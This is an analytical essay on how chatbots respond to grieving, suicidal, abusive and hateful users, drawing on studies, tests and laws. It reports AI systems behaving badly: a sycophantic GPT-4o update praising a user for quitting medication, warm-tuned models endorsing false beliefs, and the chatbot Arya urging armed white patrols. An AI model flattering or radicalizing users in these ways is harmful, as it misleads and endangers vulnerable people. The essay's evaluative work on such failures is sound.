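Suppose a man writes that he can't see the point of anything since his wife died, and the system blocks its draft reply, shows a hotline number and ends the chat. Even if the number is correct, he may conclude from being cut off that he shouldn't mention his feelings again. A better reply would respond to what he wrote about his wife, ask whether he is thinking of ending his life, give the number, and keep the conversation open while he decides whether to call.

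A hotline number also has to work where the user lives. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT refers suicidal users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. Someone who is grieving but in no danger might be better served by a bereavement group or help with the funeral paperwork than by a hotline.

Hotline referrals address sudden crises and can miss harm that builds slowly. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, studies delusions that develop over long conversations as a chatbot confirms one distorted idea after another. The user may never send a message that would trigger a referral.

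Common Sense Media tested how reliably ChatGPT refers teenagers to help. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a medical professional. In tests from 25 August to 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, the chatbot didn't offer a crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. These results are newer and less encouraging than OpenAI's May figures. Bonifacic (2026) reported the group's verdict on 8 October in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The test doesn't show whether the teen settings made referrals worse, because the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of tests.

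### Handing over to a person

A handover can mean a customer-service agent joining the chat, a company's reviewer reading it later, or a relative receiving an alert. In each case, somebody has to be available and know what the user has already written.

OpenAI's 2025 policy was to send conversations about planned violence against others to a small team that could ban accounts. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A larger team would work faster, but more strangers would read private conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts to improve its models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information.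 A user in despair might reasonably accept having their messages read for safety but object to having them read to improve a model.

User reports don't help if the company ignores them. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes researchers who posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for the European Union. OpenAI didn't answer 19 of their 20 reports.

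#### Do parental alerts work?

Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. To find out what triggers an alert, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers posed as four teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or had an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. They disclosed these problems explicitly from the start, but no alert arrived, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

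Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce four alerts. Two came before ChatGPT for Teens launched, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Later conversations on the same subjects led to no further alerts, and the parent couldn't tell from the messages when the worrying conversation had taken place.

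Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. That could explain why some accounts sent no alerts, but others had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media's conclusion is still only one possible explanation, because the old accounts differed from the new ones in several ways. A clearer test would be to link a new account and one with months of homework questions for a full day, then send the same disclosure from each. Whatever the cause, parents can't count on an alert after a first disclosure.

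Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), which covers five therapy apps and more than 3,100 exchanges, rates one popular app an unacceptable risk but also identifies a safer, faster design. In the group's evaluations of apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

But calling a parent is not always safe. One of the invented teenagers had an abusive father and wrote that he would hurt her if anyone contacted him. Alerting him might have put her in more danger than sending no alert, so a good system would let a teenager name another adult, or have a trained person read the conversation first. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who would be able to choose a trusted contact.

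### What do OpenAI's scores measure?

OpenAI claims that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies by 65–80%. That figure is an estimate from real ChatGPT traffic. The company also ran automated tests on difficult conversations, and asked clinicians to compare more than 1,800 replies. The three methods give different answers:

| Subject | Fall in real traffic | Fall on difficult tests | Fall according to clinicians |
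|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 90% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 95% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The columns therefore can't be compared directly, though the clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row.

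The addendum to the GPT-5 system card reports the largest improvements. OpenAI's August model scored 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, while the October model scored 0.926 and 0.976. The tests didn't exist when the August model was launched, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. Like the hate tests in the same addendum, they use conversations that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, so the August model's low scores partly reflect how the company chose the conversations.

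OpenAI's control of the whole process is a more basic limitation. It wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it, and used language models to grade the replies against it, so a model could score well by following a mistaken standard. If the standard gave full credit for any reply containing a hotline number, a model that pasted in the number and ended the chat would score perfectly. The traffic estimate is also limited to conversations that OpenAI's detector finds. If the detector misses people who express distress indirectly, the estimate leaves out the replies they receive.

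Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71–77% of cases, which further limits what the scores can show. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who each rejected half the replies at random would still agree half the time. The October model's 92.6% therefore measures how consistently it follows one set of rules, not how many of its replies clinicians would approve. On perhaps a quarter of replies, a second clinician would have disagreed with the first. Developers could report these disagreements separately from replies that all experts reject, which are clear failures, because experts who disagree may be taking different but legitimate approaches to the same patient.

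Outside evidence suggests that newer models respond better to distress. The MIT lab behind the study of heavy users found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, and Nicholls rated GPT-5.2 safe and GPT-4o dangerous. The size of the improvement is much less certain. An anonymous member of OpenAI's wellbeing council told the Observer that parts of the process were "opaque", and council members didn't know how the company had estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania.

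### Warmth and honesty

People in distress usually want a warm reply, and sometimes they need to be told that they are wrong. Warmth and correction can conflict in training. If raters prefer replies that make users feel supported, a model can easily score well by agreeing with the user.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* admits that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o aimed to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, the model congratulated them on standing up for themselves. OpenAI had not noticed the problem before launch and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The episode shows that an agreeable model can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that warmth was the cause, because an update changes many things at once.

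In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to write more warmly, then tested them on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Versions trained to be cold did not deteriorate in the same way, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result.

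This is good evidence that warmth training can reduce honesty, but it doesn't prove that warm models have to be dishonest. The researchers trained for warmth without also rewarding accuracy, and a developer can reward both. OpenAI's reply about the aircraft, which acknowledges the fear but rejects the belief, shows what the result might look like. To check the training, a tester can ask the same factual question twice, first neutrally and then as someone who is grieving. The facts in the two answers should match, even if the wording differs.

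A bereaved mother might write that her son would have lived if she had rung the doctor sooner. A chatbot trained only to comfort her will say that nothing could have been done, which it doesn't know. It could honestly say that she is judging her decision with information she didn't have at the time. That reply is also kinder in the long run, because she won't discover from the medical records that the chatbot made up its reassurance.

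### Can an AI system judge empathy?

Developers can't have experts read millions of replies, so they use language models as judges. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Three communication experts, a group of paid online workers and three models rated 200 conversations in which someone discussed a personal problem and a human tried to help. They answered 21 questions, such as how much the helper encouraged the other person to say more.

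The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa (again, 1 is perfect), in which large disagreements count much more than small ones:

penalty = (difference between two ratings / largest possible difference)²

On a five-point scale, a one-point disagreement has a penalty of 1/16, and a four-point disagreement has a penalty of 1. The table shows how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro and the online workers each agreed with the experts' median rating, and how closely the experts agreed with one another.

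| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Online workers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Did the helper encourage elaboration? | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did the helper validate emotions? | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Did the helper dismiss emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

A model can therefore replace an expert for some questions, particularly those with visible signs in the text, such as whether the helper asked anything. It did badly at recognizing dismissal, which matters most for insensitive replies. One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everyone has. Online workers were divided, and one counted it as validation. A developer using an AI judge to find callous replies could miss many of them even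 if the judge did excellently on the other questions.

Even the experts may not know how a reply felt to the person who received it. In one of the four collections, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. Across six aspects of empathy, the experts' median agreement with these ratings was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the online workers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the recipients and the workers may both have been generous out of politeness. Another possible explanation is that experts value techniques that recipients don't notice. The helpers were human and most exchanges were short, so the results may not hold for long conversations with a chatbot.

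### Bereavement in ordinary services

A bank or airline has to stop making a death harder to deal with, but it doesn't need to provide therapy. Much of the work involves records and scripts. Hospice NZ warns businesses that automated responses and rigid rules can make things worse for a dying customer, and recommends human conversations and training for frontline staff.

**Companies should record a death once.** The first person or program to learn of a death should enter it in a record that billing, marketing and the call centre all use. Regan Walsh had to repeat her news because the cable company's assistant apparently passed nothing on. The British government's Tell Us Once service already passes news of a death to many departments. Companies need a safeguard, because a false record could freeze a living customer's account. They can stop advertising immediately and wait for proof before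 closing anything.

The same record should switch off sales prompts, including renewal offers, birthday messages, satisfaction surveys and any line in the system prompt about keeping customers. Walsh's case showed that human agents' scripts need the same change.

The system should offer a human agent in its first reply after someone mentions a death, and give the agent a summary of the conversation. Some people would rather finish a form at midnight than speak to anyone, so the automated route should remain open. If no agent is on duty, the reply should include a time when one will be.

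**Disclosing automation.** A customer should know that a program wrote the condolence. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. But hiding the program's role would exploit grieving customers' trust and would probably make them angrier if they found out. The label also weakens a short condolence less than a long, emotional one.

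These measures could produce a reply like this to the widow who wants to cancel her husband's seat: "I'm sorry that your husband has died. I'm the airline's automated assistant. I have cancelled his seat, and the full refund will go to the card you used. You don't need to send us anything. If you would like to speak to someone, I can connect you now, and they will already know what has happened." A template could produce this reply as well as a language model could, provided the cancellation and refund have gone through.

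Disclosure is the only one of the four measures with experimental evidence. That evidence covers its drawbacks, not its benefits, and doesn't come from bereaved customers. The case for all four measures rests on complaints, professional advice and common sense. The three besides disclosure would be easy to test. For example, a company could introduce the shared record in half of its call centres and count how often bereaved customers have to repeat the news, how many sales offers they receive, and how many complain.

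Checklists can help a company see what its chatbot lacks, but they don't measure quality, so a chatbot that meets every item could still send a cold reply. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist derived from 43 earlier studies. The checklist includes whether a chatbot states its limits, detects a crisis and refers users to professionals. When the researchers applied it to Woebot, a mental health chatbot, they found that important information was hard to find in the company's material and that empathy was hard to assess.

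### What California and New York require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Both cover systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| When a user is in crisis | The operator must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service | The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions and must refer the user to a crisis service |
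| Telling users it is AI | Required if a reasonable person might think it human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours | Required at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California also requires operators to publish their protocol. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, detection improves or false alarms become more common. It would be more useful alongside an independent test like Common Sense Media's, which counts missed referrals.

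Neither law sets a standard for the rest of the reply. A companion could satisfy the referral duty by showing a hotline number and then abruptly ending the chat or continuing to agree with a delusion. Both laws also exempt systems used only for customer service, so they wouldn't have helped Regan Walsh.

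## How should a chatbot answer hateful or abusive users?

A widow who has already explained her husband's death three times may swear at the airline's chatbot. Another user may insult it for fun, and a third may want it to agree that immigrants are ruining the country. A chatbot can respond to such messages in roughly six ways:

- ignore the abuse and carry on with the task
- deflect it with a joke, a vague phrase or an apology
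- refuse to take part
- challenge it by explaining what is wrong with the remark
- ask the user a question about it
- end the conversation

How a chatbot should answer depends largely on who else is reading. The widow's swearing probably hurts nobody, but a remark about immigrants in a public thread can hurt many people.

### Voice assistants that took insults politely

From 2011 to April 2019, Apple's Siri answered a common sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", according to HuffPost UK's *People Are Asking Alexa Depressingly Sexist Questions*. Amazon's Alexa thanked the user for the feedback. Journalists drew attention to such replies in 2017, and in 2018 more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking for firmer ones.

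In 2019 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used Siri's reply as the title of a critical report. *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (World Economic Forum, 2019) summarises the report's argument that most assistants had feminine names, voices and personalities, and that their polite answers to insults reinforced gender bias and normalised sexist harassment. CBS News quotes UNESCO's description of Siri as seemingly "tolerant and occasionally inviting of male sexual advances". Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that" by the time the report came out, but UNESCO still considered it submissive.

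Companies have since made their assistants more assertive, and some assistants now scold abusive users or explain the effects of verbal harassment. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) questions whether this helps. It points out that companies don't release conversations with voice assistants, so researchers usually write the insults themselves and study the replies. Nobody outside the companies knows how many real users are abusive, or how many are joking.

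There is also little evidence that insulting a machine makes people treat women worse. A 2008 study that Lima and Morisseau discuss found that users insulted a chatbot more often and more aggressively than people insult each other, but seemed to know their words were harmless. In a 2018 study, people who were abusive towards robots also posted more abuse on Twitter. The researchers attributed this to antisocial individuals rather than to a general effect of talking to robots.

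If the problem is small, a lecture from a machine may only irritate people. It could also let a company look progressive while it ignores sexism among its own staff. This objection is persuasive when someone is alone with a phone, but weaker when other people can hear, because, as Lima and Morisseau accept, they will probably take a sexist remark as referring to real women. A child at the dinner table, for example, hears both the insult and Alexa's thanks for it. A company can also replace a flirtatious reply, such as the joke about blushing that someone at Apple chose, with a flat one that avoids the problems of both flirting and lecturing.

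### How often do users abuse chatbots?

There are better records of conversations with text chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare models.

Researchers ran two detectors on nearly 1.5 million user messages. One was a list of word patterns for abuse such as insults, threats and orders to ignore the safety rules. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, using its labels for harassment and hate. The two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12). The word patterns caught users who tried to override the rules without offensive language, while the classifier caught requests for racist jokes, which are toxic but not aimed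 at the chatbot.

Many flags were wrong, so Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of them. They then estimated:

mistreatment rate = sum over the groups of flagged messages (messages in group × share confirmed) / all user messages

The groups work out like this:

| Flagged by | Messages | Share confirmed | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,260 |
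| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,130 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,070 |

That makes about 13,500 cases, or 0.90% of user messages. Attempts to override the safety rules made up about 0.35% of all messages and pressure for sexual content another 0.32%, so most of the cases were probably not insults.

People visit Chatbot Arena partly to provoke models, so the 0.90% rate does not apply to ordinary use. It may be too low even for that site. A human read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 missed cases. The sample is tiny, but there are so many unflagged messages that even a small share of missed cases among them would raise the total a lot.

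Attempts to override the rules were most common in the opening message, which is consistent with people arriving with a prepared trick. Insults and threats became more common later in conversations. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the word patterns flagged them in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Frustration with bad answers is a likely reason.

### Do apologies make users angrier?

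After a chatbot apologised, the word patterns flagged 3.16% of the users' next messages as hostile, compared with 1.66% after other replies. That is about 15 extra hostile messages per thousand apologies. Zeng and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of hostility after an apology / odds of hostility after other replies

The odds are the probability of hostility divided by the probability of no hostility, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio was 1.56 after adjusting for refusals, reply length and similar factors, and 1.25 after also adjusting for whether the user's previous message was hostile. The moderation classifier gave higher ratios, 2.19 and 1.64, so errors in the word patterns don't explain the result.

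Yet models that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models). Both results can be true at once, as an invented example shows:

| | Share of replies with an apology | Hostility after an apology | Hostility after other replies | Overall hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 2% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Model B | 5% | 6% | 4% | 4.1% |

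Each model gets more hostility after an apology than after its other replies. Model A still gets less hostility overall than the others, either because its users are calmer or because its answers are better.

Neither result shows what effect an apology has. A chatbot that fails to fix a user's code for the third time is likely to apologise, and the user is likely to be angry whether it does or not. The comparison between models has a similar problem, since developers who trained a model to be polite probably also trained it to be useful. Zeng and colleagues suggest that apologetic models may also attract calmer users, but this is doubtful because how often a model apologised had almost no correlation (0.05) with hostility in users' opening messages, before it had replied.

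To find out whether apologies do harm, a company would have to randomly add one to half of the same set of failed answers. Until someone does that, the most useful detail may be that 57% of the genuine apologies in a small sample only deflected the complaint. Zeng and colleagues advise developers to improve the answer instead of apologising again, which is sensible even if apologies are harmless.

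### Private chats with people who had posted abuse

Most moderators delete abusive comments or ban the people who write them. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried having chatbots talk to these people instead. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities and sent private invitations to people whose comments had been removed by moderators or automated tools and scored as highly toxic by Perspective. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no chat. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4.

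In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Depending on the group, it then explained the problem plainly, told a story or cited the community's rules. Many participants found it condescending, and one asked whether its actual purpose was "to piss me off". For the second wave, the researchers made the tone more casual and the opening question broader. The chatbot asked what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had done anything online they weren't proud of.

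| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

The broader questions may well have helped, but the second wave's invitation also didn't mention the removed comment. People accepted it at less than half the rate of the first, so those who did may have been more agreeable to begin with. Self-reflection also doesn't always mean regret. One participant reflected that they enjoyed venting "vitriol" from behind a keyboard.

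Foote and colleagues then compared people's Reddit comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. No version of the chatbot had a statistically significant effect on average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, later removals or how much people posted. In the second wave, there was also no statistically significant effect on account suspensions. People who had reflected on their behaviour didn't improve more than those who hadn't.

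The chats were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the study could have missed a small effect. People with a more toxic history were also more likely to have hostile conversations, so the thoughtful participants may have been people who rarely posted abuse anyway and had little room to improve. Even so, this is the best available test of whether a chatbot can talk people out of abusive behaviour, because it measured what they did afterwards, and the transcripts alone would have made the second wave look like a success.

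The chatbots stayed calm when participants cursed at them, and most people who tried to provoke them soon got bored, which is some evidence for replying calmly.

### Counterspeech in front of bystanders

A public reply to a hateful post also reaches people who read the thread and write nothing. Such counterspeech may matter more to them than to the person who wrote the post. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, built a chatbot called Civilbot to study this. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who found the "toxic persona" feature.)

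The results cover 52 young people in China who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet online. On an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, each participant picked eight discussions that contained a hateful post about gender, race, region or occupation. They answered some questions, saw Civilbot's reply and answered more questions. GPT-5 had written the replies in eight styles, which combined three choices:

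- a question or a statement
- a friendly or a harsh tone
- an appeal to reason or to emotion

On a five-point scale, participants gave Civilbot 3.33 for credibility and 3.31 for overall agreement, but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. They complained that its arguments were formulaic and missed the point of the post. Appeals to reason did significantly better than appeals to emotion, especially in a friendly tone. When Civilbot said it stood with a targeted group, one participant dismissed this as "just typing words". Participants also found some replies excessive when the original post was only mildly hostile.

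The effects on behaviour were much weaker. Wang and colleagues asked participants how confident they felt about answering hate speech and how willing they were to join in. Both rose only modestly after Civilbot's replies, and none of the three style choices made a significant difference. Wang and colleagues credit a friendly tone with raising both, but their own test of tone found no significant effect (p = 0.198). Participants were also only reporting what they might do, within minutes of reading a reply. No comparison group saw the post without a reply, so Civilbot may not have caused even the modest rise.

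The interviews suggest why the average changed so little. A good reply encouraged some people to join in, but others felt Civilbot had already done the job and that a "like" was enough. After a poor reply, some participants lost confidence, while others wanted to correct it. A platform that counted only new comments could miss people who felt reassured and stayed silent.

Participants already opposed hate speech, so the study can't show whether Civilbot would persuade someone who half agreed with the post. Foote and colleagues cite a 2021 field experiment in which empathetic counterspeech reduced racist hate speech on social media. That result is encouraging for public replies, but the experiment predates today's chatbots.

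### Users with a grievance

Some users bring a chatbot a grievance that is turning into hatred. A man who has lost his job may start by complaining about his employer and end by asking whether violence against immigrants would be justified. The Christchurch Call Foundation built a benchmark called Elevate for such conversations. The foundation supports an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the murder of 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019.

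*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a way to test how chatbots handle such conversations. Researchers write scenarios based on real extremist material and have them checked by a panel that includes people who help others leave extremist movements. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot over several turns. Human and AI judges grade the whole conversation, using experts' judgements as the standard.

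The foundation tested 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the project, describes two kinds of scenario in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). In one, the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In the other, the user mainly wants to talk about a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid making it more extreme. The most basic rule is that a chatbot should never endorse or introduce an extremist idea.

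If the man who lost his job asks for a text that glorifies an attack, the chatbot should refuse. But if he writes that immigrants took his job, a refusal would leave him to discuss it only with people who agree. The chatbot could take the loss of his job seriously and still dispute that immigrants as a group are to blame. Correcting him immediately might earn points on the ADL's index, which rewards challenges to hateful ideas, but he may stop listening.

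Critics could object that many such people are only venting. Rice accepts that experts disagree about where the danger begins, and a chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it. This rule is practical, but it hides the disagreement because, with five judges, a three-to-two vote would count the same as a unanimous one. The benchmark also grades what the chatbot writes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that real users become less violent.

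Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes test conversations from *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism. In a conversation about crime by migrants, the chatbot Arya told the user to arm their household and form a patrol of white men. Nomi, an AI companion, at first defended feminism against a user's complaints but gave up after ten exchanges. These single examples don't show how often either chatbot fails, but testing only Nomi's first reply would have missed the problem.

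### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end chats in its consumer products. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) limits this to "rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive user interactions". Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* gives requests for sexual content involving minors as an example.

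Anthropic let Claude leave distressing conversations mainly to protect the model's possible welfare, not to protect users. The company wrote that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, meaning whether its interests could matter in their own right, but it wanted easy ways to reduce possible harm in case they do. AINews' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* adds that Claude showed a strong aversion to harmful tasks in tests before release. That aversion might reflect something like distress, or only training to refuse such tasks.

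The reasoning rests only on there being some chance that Claude can suffer and on the inconvenience to users being small. It is small for most users, who can't add to the closed thread but can start a new one or edit an earlier message. A determined abuser can do the same, so the feature will hardly stop one.

Ending a conversation would be much more harmful for someone in a crisis, whose anger can look like abuse. According to AINews, Claude doesn't end a conversation if there are signs of self-harm or urgent danger. This exception is essential, but it works only if the model detects the signs, and chatbots can miss despair that people express indirectly. A customer-service bot should also pass the conversation to a person before closing it, because the customer may have no other way to reach the company.

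### Private chats and public platforms

No study has compared all six responses with the same users. The evidence for each is uneven, and some of it comes from complaints or correlations.

| Response | In a private chat | On a public platform |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Reasonable for a passing insult, especially if the chatbot can fix what made the user angry; untested | Avoids an argument, but readers may take silence for acceptance |
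| Deflect | Flirtatious jokes have no clear benefit; more hostility follows apologies, but they may not cause it | UNESCO's objection is strongest here, because other people see the reply |
| Refuse | Necessary when the user wants hateful text; hostility often follows, with no proof of cause | Necessary for the same requests, and best kept short |
| Challenge | Some people reflect, but the Reddit experiment found no change in behaviour | Bystanders find reasoned replies moderately credible; no proven effect on what they do |
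| Ask a question | Broad questions went with more reflection and less hostility, among different volunteers | May prompt thought, but also invites the user to post more hate |
| End the conversation | A last resort for persistent abuse, never in a crisis; no evidence that it reduces abuse | The bot can stop replying, but the user can keep posting |

In private conversations, a chatbot should usually deal with the user's problem first and keep any comment on their language short. If the abuse targets a group, the chatbot can disagree once, give a reason and ask what happened. The evidence doesn't support repeating the objection, and the complaints about condescension are a reason not to.

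In public, a short factual correction is easier to justify, because it may help readers even if the poster never changes. The bot should answer the specific claim and leave declarations of solidarity to people. It shouldn't answer every mildly rude post. An output filter should also check each reply before it appears, since Grok went wrong in this kind of hateful thread.
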